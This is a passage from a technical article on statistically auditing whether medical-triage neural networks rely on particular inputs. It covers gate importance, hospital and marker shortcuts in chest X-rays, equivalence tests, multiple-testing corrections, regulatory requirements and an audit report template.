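In the same experiment, a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the internal activity of the most biased network with an AUC of 0.92, but it did almost as well, 0.91, on the balanced network. Information can be present inside a network without having much influence on its output, so recovering it this way is weak evidence that the network uses it.

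### Learned gates and an exact sign-flip test

Some networks contain gates, which multiply each input by a learned number between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 may indicate that the input matters. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, October 2026) compared gates with removal and retraining. The networks in the study estimated four properties of a simulated patch of brain from seven summaries of its electrical signals. Because the signals were simulated, the true properties were known.

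Removing the total power of the signal and retraining lowered the explained share of variance by 0.21, five times as much as removing any other input. Yet total power had the lowest or second-lowest importance according to the gates. Across all seven inputs, the rank correlation between gate importance and the drop after retraining was −0.61 for independent gates and −0.56 for gates constrained to a fixed sum. The independent gates did not reduce accuracy, so a poor fit does not explain the disagreement.

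To test whether the negative correlation was an accident of training, Deshmukh and colleagues repeated everything with nine seeds and used an exact sign-flip test:

1. Calculate the correlation for each seed, and average the nine values.
2. Assume under the null hypothesis that each value was equally likely to have come out with the opposite sign.
3. Calculate the average for all 2⁹, or 512, combinations of signs.
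4. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

All nine correlations were negative. Only two of the 512 possible combinations of signs, all negative and all positive, give an average that extreme, so p = 2/512, or 0.0039. This is the smallest value possible with nine seeds, and Deshmukh and colleagues rightly advise reading it as "all seeds agreed". With five seeds the smallest possible value is 2/32, or 0.06, so an auditor needs at least six seeds to use this test at the 5% level.

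The nine seeds show that the result would recur with the same seven inputs, but they don't show that gates generally rank inputs in reverse order of importance. Two random rankings of seven inputs have a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in six.

It is also unclear whether the gates misrepresented what their own networks used. Deshmukh and colleagues call removal and retraining the gold standard, but its results describe new networks. The gates favoured dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility, which both describe how fast the signal oscillates. A network retrained without one could use the other, so retraining may have understated how much the gated networks relied on them. Shuffling the inputs of the gated networks would have been a fairer comparison. Still, a gate's value is not reliable evidence of an input's importance without such a check, because later weights can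 cancel the gate's effect.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Controls with a planted signal show what a test can detect. In real networks, working out which signal to test for has often been harder than detecting it.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on X-rays from two of them, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% at the NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital system, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861.

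The drop in Indiana raised the suspicion that the network was using the hospital system to predict pneumonia, and two experiments supported it. In the first, a network trained to name the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, so the images did contain that information. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two systems, in effect a positive control of varying strength. When the two systems had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the training systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

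Permutation importance would not have found the problem, because the network received only pixels and there was no hospital column to shuffle. Swapping one corner of the image between hospitals might have changed some scores, because the metal markers that technicians place there were especially informative. But the network that identified hospitals could recognize the NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 of the 49 image regions, on average. The remaining regions could therefore make up for the loss of one, as with the three scanner columns.

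The eight-patient test would probably have given a warning. An auditor could have taken only patients without pneumonia and shuffled the hospital labels among their scores. A small p-value would have justified a closer look, but it would not have proved that the network used the hospital, because Mount Sinai's patients were also older and probably sicker. To show direct use, the auditor would have had to make the same X-ray look like one from another hospital, as Mazhar and Galhotra later did.

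Using X-rays from a single hospital would not have removed the risk. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' portable X-rays apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed and carried distinctive text, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images.

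### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that recognised COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so a network could tell them apart by any difference between the sources rather than by signs of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

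Heat maps then highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and DeGrave and colleagues tested these markers by swapping them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one.

For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated p with the same formula as in the eight-patient test. No random patch lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, so p was 1/1,001. Four raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, so p was 5/1,001. The changed outputs alone prove that the network depends on the markers. The random patches test whether the marker matters more than an arbitrary piece of the image pasted in the same way, which helps to rule out an effect of the pasting itself. The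 p-values come from one pair of images, so they don't show how often markers matter in other patients.

A permutation test showed the reliance, but only after researchers had seen from the heat maps what to test. Testing on external data alone would have been incomplete, because the networks also used the patient's position. Position differed between positive and negative images in both of the study's data sets, so a network could use it in a new hospital and still appear accurate.

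Removing the markers did not solve the problem. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, suspected differences in contrast and sharpness, which affect the whole image. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to detect the alteration. Each detector then had to pass two controls. On COVID-19 data from a single group of hospitals, where the researchers expected no shortcut of this kind, the detectors separated ill from healthy patients with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the chance level of 0.5. When the researchers planted a shortcut, the detectors separated the two groups perfectly.

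On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the detectors separated ill from healthy patients with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, although they had not been trained to recognize disease. On three other collections, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, about the same range as the negative control. These results describe only the data, but a diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set and about 0.6 elsewhere, which is consistent with the network relying on such image differences.

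Newer models have similar problems. *RoentMod* (2025) used a generative model to add one disease at a time to normal X-rays and found that this changed the predictions for all the other diseases in every model tested. Part of the change may be legitimate because lung diseases often occur together. A generated edit can also alter more than intended.

### Inputs that nobody named

In both cases, someone had to think of the hospital, the marker or the contrast before a test could examine it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise notes that tests based on altered inputs generally require expert knowledge of what to alter. A table of patient records is easier to test because its columns already list the inputs to examine, but that list omits any property spread over several columns.

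Experts can name some of the inputs to test for. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a well-known example, the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Networks can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse, and would then miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Only someone who knows how hospitals treat the condition would think to test for the drain.

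Language models can add to the list. UNMASK uses one to propose patterns in a text collection and write each as a short piece of code, so that software can find every text containing it. In a collection of online comments, this method recovered six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had labelled, but not "male" or "female". It cannot propose a topic or style that no simple code captures. In one dataset for evaluating reward models, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical checks. According to UNMASK, either the data contained no shortcut or the code could not express one.

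A clean audit is therefore evidence only against the use of inputs on the auditor's list, and only for effects of the sizes that the test could detect in the positive controls. This conclusion also depends on the assumption that nobody built the model to mislead its auditor.

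## Deciding and reporting in a safety evaluation

After an audit, the hospital must decide whether to keep the triage network as it is, change it or stop using it. A p-value is a poor basis for that decision, because it depends on how many patients the auditor tested as well as on how much the network uses the input.

### Setting a tolerance in advance

A trained network almost always depends at least slightly on any given input, so with enough cases nearly every input becomes statistically significant. Suppose that shuffling the day of the week changes 1% of the triage network's answers. In every 1,000 patients, on average 5.5 answers become wrong and 4.5 become right, so the error rate rises by 0.1 points. In an audit of 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.32 points, so the rise can't be distinguished from noise. In an audit of 100,000, the standard error is 0.03 points and p is about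 0.002, even though the effect is just as trivial.

The auditor therefore needs a tolerance, the largest effect that the hospital is willing to accept. Mazhar and Galhotra include one in their definition of a successful removal, which requires the average absolute change in output to be at most δ. Setting δ = 0 gives the strictest version. They also mention a relative criterion, based on how far the influence has fallen from its level in the original network. The relative criterion requires access to the original network, and it can leave a serious effect in place, since a 90% cut in a 40-point effect still leaves 4 points.

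One way to choose a tolerance is to work back from the harm. If switching the scanner entry changes the answer between "urgent" and "not urgent" for 1% of patients, then 500 people a year get an answer that depends on that entry in a hospital with 50,000 annual arrivals. Doctors can judge whether 500 is too many, which is easier than judging whether a mean squared output change of 8 is too large. They should set the tolerance before anyone runs the test, because a developer who has already measured 1.3% may be inclined to accept a tolerance of 1.5%.

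### Showing that an input does not matter

A network is more likely to pass an ordinary significance test when the audit is careless. A developer who wants to report "no significant effect of scanner type" can simply test very few patients. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the tolerance, so the network passes only if there is enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

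Suppose the tolerance is 1% of patients. The auditor switches the scanner entry for n patients and counts the answers that change. The network passes if so few changes would occur at most 5% of the time when the true share is 1%. With no changes at all, this takes 299 patients, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05 (the 3/n bound again). An auditor who wants to allow for a few changes needs more patients:

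| Patients tested | Changes allowed | Chance of passing if the true share is 0.2% | Chance of passing if the true share is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 39% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% | 46% |

In every row, a network whose true share is 1% or more passes at most 5% of the time. Testing more patients mainly raises the chance that a network with a true share well below 1% passes, which gives developers a reason to pay for a larger audit. The auditor has to choose the number of patients beforehand. An auditor who tests 299, sees one change and continues to 473 has given the network two chances to pass, so a network with a true share of 1% would pass more than 5% of the time.

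For an average, such as the mean absolute change in score, the network passes if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is below the tolerance. Suppose the average change is 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 4 across patients, and the tolerance is 2 points. With 50 patients, the upper end is 1.2 + 1.645 × 4/√50, or 2.1, and the network fails. With 1,000 patients it is 1.4, and the network passes. To have a 90% chance of passing, the audit needs about

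n = 8.6 × s² / (δ − μ)²

patients, where s is the standard deviation, μ is the true average and δ is the tolerance. This gives 215 patients if μ is 1.2 but about 3,400 if it is 1.8. The auditor can estimate s and μ from a small pilot study on other patients.

CAFÉ's bootstrap rule is designed to detect influence, which it reports when the 5th percentile is above zero. To clear a network, the auditor would instead check that the 95th percentile is below the tolerance, but this doesn't work when changes are rare. If none of 240 test cases changes, every bootstrap average is zero and so is the 95th percentile, yet the true share of changes could be as high as 1.2%. Counting changes, as in the table, avoids this mistake.

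Permutation importance can be positive or negative, so showing that it is small requires two tests: one against a rise as large as the tolerance and one against an equally large fall. Both reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies between −δ and δ. For the single shuffle of the scanner column, which raised the error rate by 3 points with a standard error of 0.83, that interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points. The conclusion depends on the tolerance:

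- With a tolerance of 5 points, the effect is acceptably small, although it is clearly not zero.
- With a tolerance of 1 point, it is too large.
- With a tolerance of 2 points, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs more patients.

Claims about accuracy usually require larger audits. If 7% of answers change but the error rate stays the same on average, an auditor needs about 7,600 patients for a 90% chance of showing that the change in error is within 1 percentage point. Even then, the faulty network that favours one admission desk would pass the audit, so the tolerance for a claim about use has to apply to the change in output.

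### Correcting for many inputs

If an auditor tests 20 independent inputs at the 5% level and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor rejects an input's null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. A p-value that small requires at least 399 shuffles. With exactly 399, a single shuffle that does at least as well as the real data prevents rejection. With 9,999, the auditor can still reject with up to 24 such shuffles, so the result depends less on which shuffles happen to be drawn.

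Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer inputs. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, the third with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false-discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the inputs it flags. It compares the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k/20, finds the last one at or below its threshold, and flags every input up to that rank. Suppose that six of the 20 inputs have the p-values below and the other 14 are all above 0.05:

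| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0110 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.0210 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

Bonferroni flags two inputs, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold however the tests are related. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. For any other kind of dependence, the evaluator has to divide the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. The step-down bootstrap that La Rocca and Perna use can be less strict than Holm because it estimates how the tests are related.

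Holm's correction suits a short list of inputs where any single finding could lead the hospital to withdraw the network. For a first screen of, say, 2,000 words that might trigger a safety classifier, false-discovery control is a better fit. With that many words, a Bonferroni correction would require at least 39,999 shuffles per word and miss many real effects. A few false leads do little harm if the auditor follows up each flagged word with edited pairs.

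Every correction reduces power, and in a safety audit a missed danger is often worse than a false alarm. An auditor who already suspects the scanner type can name it in advance as the main question, test it at the full 5%, and apply Holm to the other 19 inputs. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 10% instead of 5%, which the auditor should report. Changed outputs from a deterministic network need no correction, because a single change proves that the network uses the input.

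Whether equivalence tests need a multiple-testing correction depends on the claim. The claim "none of the 20 inputs exceeds its tolerance" requires all 20 tests to pass. If any input exceeds its tolerance, its test passes at most 5% of the time, so this claim needs no correction. However, requiring every test to pass reduces power. If all 20 inputs are harmless and each test independently has a 90% chance of clearing its input, all 20 pass only 12% of the time. An auditor who instead reports a list of individually cleared inputs should use Holm's correction. Without it, if all 20 inputs were exactly at their tolerances and the tests were independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one would be 64%.

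### Tolerances for groups of patients

An average can hide a large effect on a few patients, as it did for the premature infants, so the tolerance should apply separately to each group the hospital cares about.

Small groups need special care because chance alone can produce large disparities in them. Ferrara criticises audits that compare a measured disparity with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule, under which one group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80% of another's. Suppose a network gives priority to half of all patients, regardless of group. In a group of 20, there is about a 13% chance that seven or fewer will get priority, which breaks the rule. But if a group of 10,000 has a rate of 42%, against 50% elsewhere, the network complies with the rule even though chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

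Ferrara's remedy is a hypothesis test that adapts to group size, using a Wald test for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. It also gives the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in each group. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for cases with too few data to detect unfairness. The method handles false alarms in small groups well. In very large groups, however, a test of whether the disparity is exactly zero will flag trivial differences, as it did for the day of the week, so the audit still needs a tolerance.

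The evaluation set for the triage network contained only ten premature infants. Even if none of the network's answers for them changed, the true share of premature infants whose answers would change could be as high as 26%, so the auditor cannot clear the network for this group at a tolerance of 1%. Doing so would require at least 299 premature infants. The auditor can use records from earlier years or other hospitals, even if the outcomes are unknown. Testing combinations of characteristics requires much more data. Five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 combinations, which would require at least 14,950 patients, or 299 for each combination.

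### New patients and new versions

An average also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose that switching the scanner entry changes the answer for 0.5% of older patients and 12% of infants. In a general hospital where 1% of patients are infants, the overall share is 0.6%, within the 1% tolerance. In a children's hospital where 20% are infants, the share for the same network is 2.8%. Anyone who knows the two group figures can calculate the share for a new mix, but the calculation is reliable only if the evaluation set included every important group and patients within each group are alike in both hospitals. If the second hospital's scans look different, the auditor has to test the network there.

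A proof that the network uses an input still holds after such a move, because changing that input in the same record still produces the same change in output. But a finding that the network makes no material use of an input may no longer hold, so the hospital should repeat the output-change test on each month's arrivals.

Retraining produces a new network, so neither kind of finding carries over. The hospital should repeat the whole audit after every update, including changes to the software that prepares the inputs. Repeated audits make a wrong pass more likely. If 12 monthly versions are all exactly at the tolerance, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 46%. A developer who retrains and resubmits after every failure also gets more chances to pass wrongly, so the report should list all the versions that failed. Developers who see which patients caused a failure can also correct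 the network for those patients alone, which is a good reason to use new patients for each audit.

### What official documents require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before a system goes on the market. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include, "where applicable", information relevant to explaining the output and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups.

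The Act comes closest to addressing input use in Annex IV, which requires technical documentation to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". Importance measures would be a natural way to do this, but the annex does not define "parameters" or prescribe a method. None of these four texts names a permutation test, the bootstrap or any other significance test. A developer could meet the threshold requirement by setting thresholds for accuracy alone.

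*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before the applicable date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

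Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published more detailed guides, which are not legally binding. In its *Accuracy guideline*, AESIA recommends significance tests for evaluating accuracy, including the Wilcoxon, Fisher and McNemar tests, along with the Bonferroni correction and the false-discovery rate. In the guideline's example, a company uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare versions of a system that ranks employees for promotion. An auditor could use the same paired tests to compare a network's results on original and altered records, but AESIA does not suggest this in this part of the guide.

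For further detail, AESIA's *Robustness guideline* refers to a technical specification from ISO/IEC (2022) that has a chapter on significance tests for classifiers. The European standard on accuracy and robustness was still in development when AESIA issued the guideline.

AESIA's *Transparency guideline* comes closer to testing inputs. It recommends explaining which changes to the information would have changed a decision, which an auditor finds out by altering a record. It also recommends measuring performance again whenever the system or its data change, and setting minimum values below which the operator retrains or stops the system. In its two examples, an insulin pump and a system for granting family aid, the developers rule out neural networks and choose decision trees and linear regression because these are easier to explain.

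*Guia d'explicabilitat de models d'IA* (2026), from the Catalan government's technology centre, CTTI, includes practical examples of feature importance and of LOCO, which leaves out one input and retrains the model. *Task 3*, from Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has a checklist that includes keeping a record of every model update and its effect on the outputs.

In April 2026, American banking supervisors replaced their 2011 rules on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "interpretability measures" as one practical way to check whether a model's design is sound, but does not mention permutation, bootstrap or significance tests. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which is narrower than safety, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing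 from the guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank regulator, the agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for medical devices in August 2025. The agency had not yet finished its general guidance on AI. In a PCCP, a manufacturer describes future changes to a model and how it will test them. The manufacturer could include the tolerance for each input in the plan, so that every update has to pass the same test.

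The FDA put the final version of its broader guidance, which covers the whole life cycle of AI-enabled devices, on its B-list for fiscal 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines the B-list as documents to publish "as resources permit". The agency was still reviewing comments on the draft in April 2026, MedTech Dive reported. The head of its device centre said developers should validate AI in the population that will use it, and that models may become less accurate over time.

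### A template for the report

An audit report needs to state exactly what the auditor tested and how large an effect the test could have missed. Annex IV of the AI Act will require test reports to be signed and dated, which makes it harder to adjust a tolerance afterwards. The example below uses the triage network from the discussion of repeated shuffles, where switching the scanner entry changed the network's answers for 140 of 1,000 patients. The version number, dates and control results are invented.

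| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does switching only the scanner entry change the answer "urgent" or "not urgent" for 1% of patients or more? The hospital fixed this tolerance on 2 March, before the test. |
| Network version | Version 4.2 as deployed, including the software that fills in missing values |
| Data | 1,000 arrivals from January and February, none of them in the training data; ten were premature infants |
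| Unit | One patient, first visit only |
| Test | Switch the entry in every record and compare answers. To pass, at most four may change. No correction, because the auditor named this input in advance. |
| Effect size | 140 answers changed (14%). Shuffling the column raised the error rate by 3 points. |
| Interval | 12% to 16% for the share of changed answers; 1.9 to 4.1 points for the rise in error (both 95%) |
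| Controls | No answers changed in a copy with the scanner weights set to zero. The test detected a planted input that changed 2% of answers in 20 of 20 networks. |
| Limits | Too few infants for a separate finding. The test does not cover traces of the scanner in the chest measurements, other hospitals or later versions. |
| Finding | The network's use of the scanner entry exceeds the tolerance. |

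If six answers had changed instead of 140, the network would not have passed, but the data would not have shown that its true share of changed answers exceeds 1% either. The report should then give the finding as "not established" and state how many patients a conclusive test would need. "No significant effect" would be misleading, because six changed answers prove that the network uses the scanner entry.
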